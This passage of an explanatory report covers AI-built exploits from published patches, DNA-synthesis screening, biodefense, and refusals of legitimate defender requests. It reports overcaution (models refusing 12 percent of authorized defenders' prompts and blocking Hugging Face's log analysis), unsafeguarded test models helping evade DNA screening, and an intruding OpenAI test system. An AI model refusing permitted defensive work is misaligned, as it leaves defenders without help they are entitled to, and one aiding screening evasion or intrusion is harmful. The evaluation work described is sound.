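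Neither count covers the partners' own products. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its software and repairs it without announcing it, neither count includes the repair. Dividing 217 by 37,966 therefore doesn't measure how many of the 10,000 flaws at the partners were fixed, and those may be the larger part of what Glasswing achieved. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found it odd that almost none of the reported flaws had patches in May and suspected a problem with the data. The 90-day convention explained much of the shortage then, but it explains less of it after seven months. Anthropic now publishes digital fingerprints of the open-source findings it has reported or plans to report, so that when it releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprints. It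 publishes nothing similar for the partners' findings.

### Reports that come with a repair

OpenAI's equivalent program, Daybreak, includes an open-source project called Patch the Planet, run with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check the models' findings and write and test patches before maintainers review anything. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs found and 64 code changes proposed across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives later totals of 1,885 issues in 65 projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted by maintainers.

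By these figures, about 24 percent of the issues had an accepted patch, twice the share for Anthropic's reports. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts a patch once maintainers accept it into the code, whereas Anthropic waits for a release, and because the early Daybreak projects had signed up to take part. Still, a tested patch leaves an overworked maintainer with less to do than a report alone. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller program that checks each finding and supplies proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, but checking so thoroughly limits how many flaws the program can report.

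Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft released fixes for 1,413 flaws in a single day in October 2026. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) notes that this was more than Microsoft had fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. September's batch of nearly 1,000 had already been about ten times the usual size. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws.

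Microsoft's figure counts fixes that customers can install, a later stage than finding a flaw or accepting a patch. But a computer is no safer until its owner installs the fix, and none of these figures measures installations. Anthropic warns that "patched" on its dashboard does not mean widely installed.

### How published fixes help attackers

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users' machines. This delay matters because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and every computer without the update still has the flaw.

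For a long time, the delay between releasing a patch and installing it was often tolerable, because few experts could build an attack from a patch and doing so took them days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) gives the example of WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit.

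The effect of faster attacks can be put as a simple subtraction:

days exposed = patch gap − days needed to build an attack

A user who installs a fix before an attacker can exploit the flaw is never exposed. Among the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from publication to release was 19 days. With that delay, an attacker who needs 30 days from publication to develop an exploit is too late to reach a user who updates at once, while one who needs two days has 17 days to use it.

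Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how far AI reduces the second number. They gave several Claude models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the patched flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two, and two older models built one each. The team then tried 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview produced eight complete attacks, at an average cost of about $2,000, and no other model produced any.

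Both tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox component ran on its own, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows attacks work only for someone who can already run a program on the machine. An attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. In June 2026, few people outside Anthropic's partner organizations could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's publicly available models did far worse, even though the team had switched off their safeguards.

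### Epoch AI's test of an open-weight model

By autumn an open-weight model could attack the whole browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each Firefox version came out. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model up to 48 hours per version to build a web page that would send the attacker a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

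GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. On a real victim's machine, the same access could have exposed saved passwords and the data that keeps a user logged in to websites.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A beginner with $1,000 and no such setup could not simply repeat the result. But a criminal group would pay for the preparation only once and could then attack successive versions of Firefox at the lower price.

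The six successes are also less independent than they look. A published fix was not enough to get past all of Firefox's protections, so the attacks on the most recent versions all used a second, unpublished flaw as well. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Someone repeating the experiment might need another unknown flaw, and the cost of finding one could be quite different.

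Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the browser is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. They suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due to be released a few days later, might do better.

The researchers told GLM-5.3 that the task was a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it refused or intervened. Apart from that statement, Ament and colleagues say, their requests looked the same as a real attacker's. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favor attackers or defenders overall, since defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. The experiment shows that, at least for Firefox in those weeks, the restrictions on closed models no longer protected users from this kind of attack.

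### Releasing fixes with less warning

Software makers can do little about how quickly attackers work, so they have to shorten the patch gap. Mozilla moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Google updates Chrome every week. If the gap fell from 19 days to seven, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack would have five days to use it instead of 17. Users would still be exposed, and for longer if the attack took less time to build. GLM-5.3 built its fastest attack in half a day.

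Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a security fix out of the public code until it is ready to ship. The gap between the fix becoming public and the user installing it then starts on release day. Open-source contributors normally review one another's changes in public, so hiding a fix means fewer people can check it. Hiding the code works less well than it used to, since Mythos Preview could build attacks from Windows patches without seeing the source. Ament and colleagues also recommend moving fixes from test versions to the main release sooner, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

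Developers can prepare other protections before they publish the fix, as a group of companies did with PHP, the programming language behind many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers then worked with OpenAI, Cloudflare and others for two months before disclosing the flaw in October 2026. The maintainers wrote the fixes while their partners prepared defenses for websites that would be slow to install the fixes. A company like Cloudflare can block malicious requests before they reach a site, even one that still runs the old software.

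The security firm Wiz had independently found the same flaw, along with a second one that the group also fixed. An attacker might have found the flaw too, so keeping it secret for two months carried some risk. The delay probably made sense for PHP because so many websites would need the update at once, but a flaw in a browser that updates itself gives less reason to wait.

### Signs of strain and signs of coping

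VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws added to the standard public catalog between January 1 and November 9, 2026. A growing catalog can mean more attacks even if attackers use only a small, steady share of it. For example, if they exploit 1 percent of cataloged flaws and the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, they exploit 1,000 flaws instead of 500, and defenders have to find those among twice as many unexploited ones.

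Most of the flaws in the larger catalog existed before anyone recorded them, so its growth does not mean that software has become worse. Developers can repair only the flaws they know about. Only one of the 1,413 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October was already under attack. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this to mean that the findings are of little use to attackers. It could also mean that the repairs came in time, and the count alone does not show which explanation is right.

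Security teams have so many fixes to install that they must decide which come first, and AI makes that decision harder too. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned one of the "unlikely" flaws into a complete attack. The ratings reflect what human experts would find worth the effort, so a team that relies on them may put off fixing a flaw that an attacker with a good model can already exploit.

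Maintainers are also changing how they accept reports. KIberblick notes that since October 26 curl has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. Its volunteers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can now read about a minor flaw before anyone has fixed it. The tradeoff is reasonable if the severity ratings are right, but riskier if an attacker can combine several minor flaws.

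Hurried patching can also cause damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once instead of in stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The update changed how CrowdStrike's software detected threats rather than fixing a flaw, but a bad patch installed everywhere at once could do similar damage. That risk helps explain why hospitals and banks test updates before installing them, and why their patch gaps are longer than a browser's.

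A typical organization could patch a flaw within the lead time if someone found it at the very beginning. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found in October that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in the magazine that published Poireault's article. Maintainers need another two weeks for a fix, so the total is about three and a half months, slightly less than the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models to lag in hacking. If the flaw were found only in the third month, or sat in a maintainer's backlog until then, the organization would probably be too late. Flaws that nobody is exploiting yet are likely to take even longer to patch.

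### Systems that nobody can patch in time

Some equipment takes far longer than three months to update. Xiao and colleagues list industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices among the systems that have suffered most from published flaws. A power plant may install updates only during planned maintenance. Hospitals often cannot change a scanner's software themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer.

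For these systems, faster attacks lengthen exposure only modestly. Suppose a water utility updates its control software every 180 days. An attacker who needed 30 days to build an attack already had 150 days to use it, and one who needs two days has 178. The larger change is that more people can exploit existing weaknesses, because a flaw that once required an expert may now require a few thousand dollars and a capable model.

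Extra money for finding flaws helps only where someone can act on the results. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months to groups including local governments, critical infrastructure operators and community banks. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic now lets customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without direct access to the model, and has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. A county that writes some of its own software could benefit quickly, but a utility that already knows its control system is vulnerable and cannot update it gains little from another scan.

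Manufacturers can support old products for longer. Microsoft had planned to end free security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025 but has extended them twice, and they now run until October 2027. Owners of older computers can therefore still get the fixes that new AI models make possible. However, owners still have to install the updates, and the extension doesn't help with specialized equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

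Where no fix is available, operators can make the flaw harder to reach. Anthropic's advice to defenders includes measures from American and British government guidance that do not depend on any particular patch: safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. A hospital can also put a vulnerable scanner on a separate network and let it communicate only with the machines that need its images, so that someone who breaks into the hospital's email cannot get from there to the scanner.

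A hospital might be able to separate its most exposed devices from the wider network within the lead time, whereas replacing them could take years of budgets. The work can begin before any model has found a flaw, because the hospital does not need to know which one an attacker will use. After separation, staff may lose remote maintenance or have to move files by hand. Because a single forgotten connection can undo the separation, a utility also needs a way to run its pumps manually if the control system fails.

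New equipment could avoid many of these flaws from the start. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common errors in handling memory, and adding built-in protections that block a whole class of attacks. These changes come too late for scanners already in use, but a hospital can require them, along with a guaranteed period of updates, when it buys new ones.

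## Using the time to prepare for biological attacks

A hospital can disconnect an old scanner that it cannot update, but nobody can isolate people that way when a new disease appears, and no vaccine reaches a whole population overnight the way a browser update can. A failed defense also does more harm. A company can often restore its computers from backups, but a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release, so a single successful attack could kill millions.

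Biology favors defenders in one respect. A hacker can work entirely from a laptop, but someone who wants to start an outbreak has to obtain biological material and equipment, find somewhere to work, and carry out experiments that often fail even for trained people. AI advice does not remove any of these steps, and the value of refusals in biology depends on how much easier the advice makes them.

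### What language models added for novices

The largest public experiment on this question ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The graders did not know which group a sample came from.

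On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent of people with models succeeded and 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

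The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could practice only during the sessions, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and it does not measure how much the models of 2026 would help.

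### What later models can do

Later models have more biological knowledge. The nonprofit SecureBio tests models for OpenAI before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists found the model useful for expert work but had to make up for its limited judgment. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November model as highly capable but reports no distinct step up in biology.

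High scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. The 2025 models also did very well on such tests, yet few of Hong's participants finished the core tasks. The gap could narrow if machines take over the manual work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

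Developers set biological risk thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was materially better than its earlier models at biological work and at refusing dangerous requests. Companies make these judgments about their own products, partly as a precaution. For example, Anthropic applied a threshold to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability.

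It is less clear how far open-weight models have come. When CAISI tested models on difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 percent for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, after Hong's trial had ended. If ability in biology has kept pace with general ability, anyone can already download a model at least as good as the ones the novices used. The trial's modest result offers some reassurance about that model but not about later ones.

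### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and also check who the customer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus on tiered customer checks. Every customer must prove their identity, and those who order a sequence of concern must also show a legitimate use for it.

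Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital design into physical material. They also show how slowly governments have acted. A US advisory board recommended focusing on synthesis in 2006, and the government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a new administration then ordered that requirement replaced.

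The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years for violations. Under the earlier system, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

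The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the 2024 rules would have introduced the 50-nucleotide limit in October 2026, so replacing them delayed the limit by about a year.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to their orders. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further criticisms reported by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the minimum length leaves room for evasion, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the required work in a short time.

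Rules outside the United States vary widely, as Mehta and Hopkins show:

| Place | Approach to screening | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mandatory for all sellers and makers, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Mandatory | Bill stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification |
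| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Published in October 2024 |
| China | No national policy | Some large suppliers follow an industry code |

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because it would also bind foreign suppliers that want to sell there.

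Progress elsewhere depends partly on private groups. The nonprofit Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund Hong's trial, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of them to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen properly, so *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) also proposes making it hard for a malicious buyer to find out which ones.

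AI design tools make screening harder because they can change a protein's sequence enough to make it look unfamiliar. But suppliers can update their software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that had recently been patched to detect AI-altered sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods because design tools will keep improving.

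### Controlling equipment and other materials

Some laboratories print DNA themselves on a benchtop synthesizer, so no supplier sees the sequence. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that this applies only to new machines. According to 王, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones. Laboratories can keep equipment for many years, so machines without this control may remain in use long after the rule takes effect.

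Controls could also cover live pathogens, plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering), and companies that carry out experiments for others. These companies could check their customers much as DNA suppliers do. Sentinel Bio is only now starting a program on these services and materials. Monrad and colleagues also know of no one working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

Most laboratory equipment is too common to restrict, since hospitals, schools and food companies use the same incubators and pipettes. It is more practical to look for suspicious combinations of purchases and report them to the police, which Sentinel Bio also plans to work on. This would require suppliers to share information about customers, many of whom would have innocent reasons for their purchases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National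 Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that the authorities lack the capacity to keep up with enforcement.

### Detecting an outbreak

If prevention fails, the response depends on how soon someone notices the attack. Doctors can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test patients' samples or wastewater for pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

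Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that health officials discover 12 days sooner will have infected about an eighth as many people, few enough that contact tracing might still work.

People infected in a biological attack may feel well for days or weeks, and the first patients may seem to have an ordinary illness, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026). INSS's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, from the US National Defense University, warns that even the best systems cannot guarantee early identification of a new agent. Attackers are expected to act covertly, so quickly identifying both the attack and its source is central, according to the CGSR (2026) summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

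A city can begin sampling its wastewater within months, but a national network takes years because it needs laboratories, trained staff, agreements to share data, and funding that continues between outbreaks. In 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard still considered outbreak detection in the United States too reactive.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

A well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles, whichever pathogen they carry. Nurses need this protection in a pandemic, and so do the people who run power plants, water systems and food deliveries, because other services depend on them. A government can buy respirators within months if factories have spare capacity. Once a pandemic begins, everyone wants them, so the government needs a stockpile and a plan for distributing it beforehand.

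Buildings can also reduce infections by bringing in fresh air, filtering the air they recirculate, or disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of airborne infection, gives a rough idea of the benefit:

P = 1 − e^(−D/Q)

P is the chance that a person in the room becomes infected, and Q is the supply of clean air. D combines how much infectious material people breathe out, how fast others breathe, and how long they stay. If 20 percent of a class would catch a disease at the current supply of clean air, doubling the supply would reduce this to about 11 percent, and quadrupling it would reduce this to about 5 percent. The equation assumes that air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone sitting next to an infected person. Cleaner air does little against diseases that spread by touch or through food.

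Schools and offices can install portable filters within weeks, but refitting ventilation systems takes years because each building has its own owner, layout and budget. Owners can begin without knowing which pathogen will appear, and their tenants would catch fewer ordinary respiratory infections in the meantime.

### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines protect people even where the air is bad, but developers usually need to know the pathogen first. Regulators first authorized a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. That was exceptionally fast and relied on years of research into related viruses. Vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

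Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body instructions for making part of a pathogen, which the immune system then learns to recognize. Manufacturers can adapt one to a new pathogen by changing the instructions and keeping most of the production process. War on the Rocks argues that faster production could also discourage attacks, because an attacker could no longer count on months without a countermeasure. This might deter a state seeking a temporary military advantage, but probably not a terrorist who would be satisfied with killing many people in the first few weeks.

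AI can speed up the search for vaccines and drugs, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled diagnostics, surveillance and medical countermeasures. New factories and clinical trial networks take years to set up, and they need money between emergencies to keep their staff. In November 2026, Gronvall was still calling for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

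*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention, detection, response and recovery in a single strategy. These measures depend on one another. For example, a vaccine factory can't begin work until someone identifies the pathogen, and respirators can keep its staff at work until the vaccine is ready.

### Years of preparation and months of delay

Nobody has measured the lead time in biology. If it resembled the four to seven months that evaluators found for hacking in mid-2026, it would be too short for almost everything described here. Even the US screening policy, which is already written, needs 11 months to take full effect. Sentinel Bio's 2030 targets are more than three years away, so a six-month lead would cover less than a sixth of that time.

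The lead times of successive models cannot be added together. If one model can help a novice with a known pathogen and its successor can help an expert design a new one, delaying the successor's abilities gives society no extra time to prepare for the first model's.

A few tasks can be done in several months. Developers can update screening software, as Horvitz's results suggest, and suppliers can tighten their checks on customers. Hospitals can rehearse their emergency plans and order respirators that factories already make.

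### Whether slow hardening makes refusals more important

One response to these timetables is to rely more on refusals, which prevent more harm while other defenses are weak. Refusals also seem to work relatively well in biology, because the UK AI Security Institute's experts have taken longer to jailbreak models there than in other fields.

But refusals can prevent only the attacks that a model's help would have made possible. For a given number of attempts N:

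Attacks prevented = N × r × (p₁ − p₀)

p₁ is the chance of success with the model's help, and p₀ is the chance without it. r is the share of attempts in which refusals deny the attacker that help, from this model or any other. Suppose 1,000 people try and one would succeed without a model. If the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, perfect refusals prevent 0.4 attacks on average. If it multiplies the chance by 10, they prevent 9. These figures are only illustrative, since Hong's trial measured laboratory tasks, not attacks. But they show why the argument for refusals depends on uplift as well as on the number of deaths an attack could cause.

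Even a small reduction in the number of attacks matters a great deal if each could kill millions. However, r is far below 1 for some models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. r also falls as attackers switch to open-weight models. Slow hardening makes each month of effective refusals more valuable, but it doesn't extend the period in which refusals are effective. Anyone who relies on refusals until vaccines and clean air are ready assumes that open-weight models will stay behind for years. Leaving dangerous material out of their training data might help, but nobody has shown that it could gain that much time.

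### Whether to concentrate on physical chokepoints

The opposite response is to spend the money on DNA screening and similar controls, on the grounds that these work whichever model an attacker uses. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for laws that require DNA screening.

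This argument is strong, but physical controls depend on models more than it suggests. SecureBio tested whether AI models would help a user get past screening. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals usually found a known method that worked against one commercial program, although the method would be inconvenient to use. The version with safeguards refused to try. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off, the model rarely refused the same task. OpenAI corrected this before release, and every version with full safeguards always refused.

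Refusals can therefore protect the screening system while its developers improve it. This is one of the few cases in biology where a delay of months could be long enough, because the defenders are updating software. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, the screening system has to withstand it without help from refusals.

Screening DNA orders also does not block every route to a biological weapon. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and a government with its own weapons program does not need a commercial supplier. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes that no single measure can close the gaps that AI creates.

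The best argument for funding DNA screening first is that it is nearly ready. The software exists, many large suppliers already use it, and Congress has bills to work from, so a modest amount of money for NIST could do a lot in the next year. Postponing the slower measures (surveillance, clean air and faster vaccines) until screening is finished would be a mistake, because they would then start years late. Unlike screening, they also work against natural pandemics, so they are useful even if no attack ever comes.

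## When refusals hold back defenders

Refusals are supposed to give defenders time, but they can also slow defenders down. The best evidence comes from software, where a request for a model's help fixing a system often looks like a request for help attacking it. For example, an engineer may have to run an exploit to check that a patch stops it, and an analyst who finds malware on a server has to learn how it hides.

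### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders' requests, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professional hackers attack them. Each conversation was one prompt and one answer. The students had permission for everything they did, so every refusal was a mistake.

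The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. The rate also varied greatly by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
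| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5 percent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. They also refused 21.8 percent of prompts that said the user had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them too.

To test this, the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the mention of permission and reported that the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Part of that drop may be chance, since a model's answers vary and some refused prompts would have succeeded on a second try without rewording. Prompts that combined an attack word with a claim of permission had the highest refusal rate, 50 percent, but judging from the other published rates, there were only about ten of them.

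The reported refusal rates are probably too high. Software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful explanation of a suspicious file. In a sample of 200 answers, the software labeled 50 percent as refusals, while human reviewers labeled 35 percent. The method also partly explains the zero for log analysis. The software assigned each prompt to the first task whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last, so it counted a request to look for malware in a log as malware analysis.

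Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but they report no result. Their study therefore shows that refusals hindered the students, but not that any team lost a system because of a refusal. A student can reword a refused question, whereas an automated defender may skip the step.

All three models date from 2024, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026.

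### The Hugging Face breach

A month earlier, an intruder had broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's security team wanted a model to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

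The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the intruder's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

The blocked task was log analysis, for which Campbell and colleagues had recorded no refusals. The results probably differed because Hugging Face had to include the actual attacks in its requests, which therefore contained far more suspicious material than a question about how to search a log.

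Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, says that switching models delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face says how long the delay was. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital facing the same refusals might have had to read the records by hand. Refusals did not hinder the intruder, which was an OpenAI system being tested with its safeguards deliberately removed. The breach was therefore not misuse, but a criminal with an unrestricted model would have had the same advantage.

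The case quickly became an argument about policy. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, as saying he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. His argument is persuasive for reading logs, which GLM-5.2 could do, but weaker for building new exploits, where GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models that summer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the company's disclosure was more restrained, saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

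### Saxe's argument about who loses more

Two weeks before that disclosure, Saxe had argued that restricting models handicaps defenders more than attackers. If attackers mostly avoid closed models, as Saxe expects, refusals mostly hinder defenders.

Saxe also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do, if they can get it. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. They also have a strong motive to adopt new tools because they are already losing. Skilled attack teams can break into almost any organization with traditional methods, so a better model helps them less. As evidence, Saxe points out that models able to write deceptive messages have been available for years without transforming crime.

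The point about skilled attackers leaves out unskilled ones, who have the most to gain from a capable model. In an Epoch AI experiment with Firefox more than three months after Saxe wrote, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for a simulated hacker of modest ability. Also, greater numbers and computing power help defenders only where a lack of them is the main constraint, and many software maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle.

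Saxe argues more convincingly that the effort should go to fixing exposed administrator pages, missing two-factor authentication, outdated software, and accounts with more privileges than they need. These fixes are ordinary system hardening, the task that models refused most often in the student competition.

The earlier formula for two layers of defense, Harm = N(1 − r)(1 − s), helps show when the argument holds. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, hardening stops 70 percent of those that get past refusals (s = 0.70), and stricter refusals raise r from 0.5 to 0.6. Successful attacks fall from 15 to 12 if s stays the same. The benefit disappears only if the stricter refusals obstruct defenders so much that s drops to 0.625 or lower.

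If most attackers have moved to open-weight models, so that the same change raises r only from 0.10 to 0.12, a drop in s from 0.70 to 0.693 is enough to cancel the benefit. These numbers are illustrative, but Saxe's argument gets stronger as open-weight models catch up, because stricter refusals then prevent fewer attacks and still hinder defenders who rely on closed models just as much.

Developers have taken a more cautious course than the wide, monitored access that Saxe recommends. They relax refusals only for people they have checked.

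### How trusted access works

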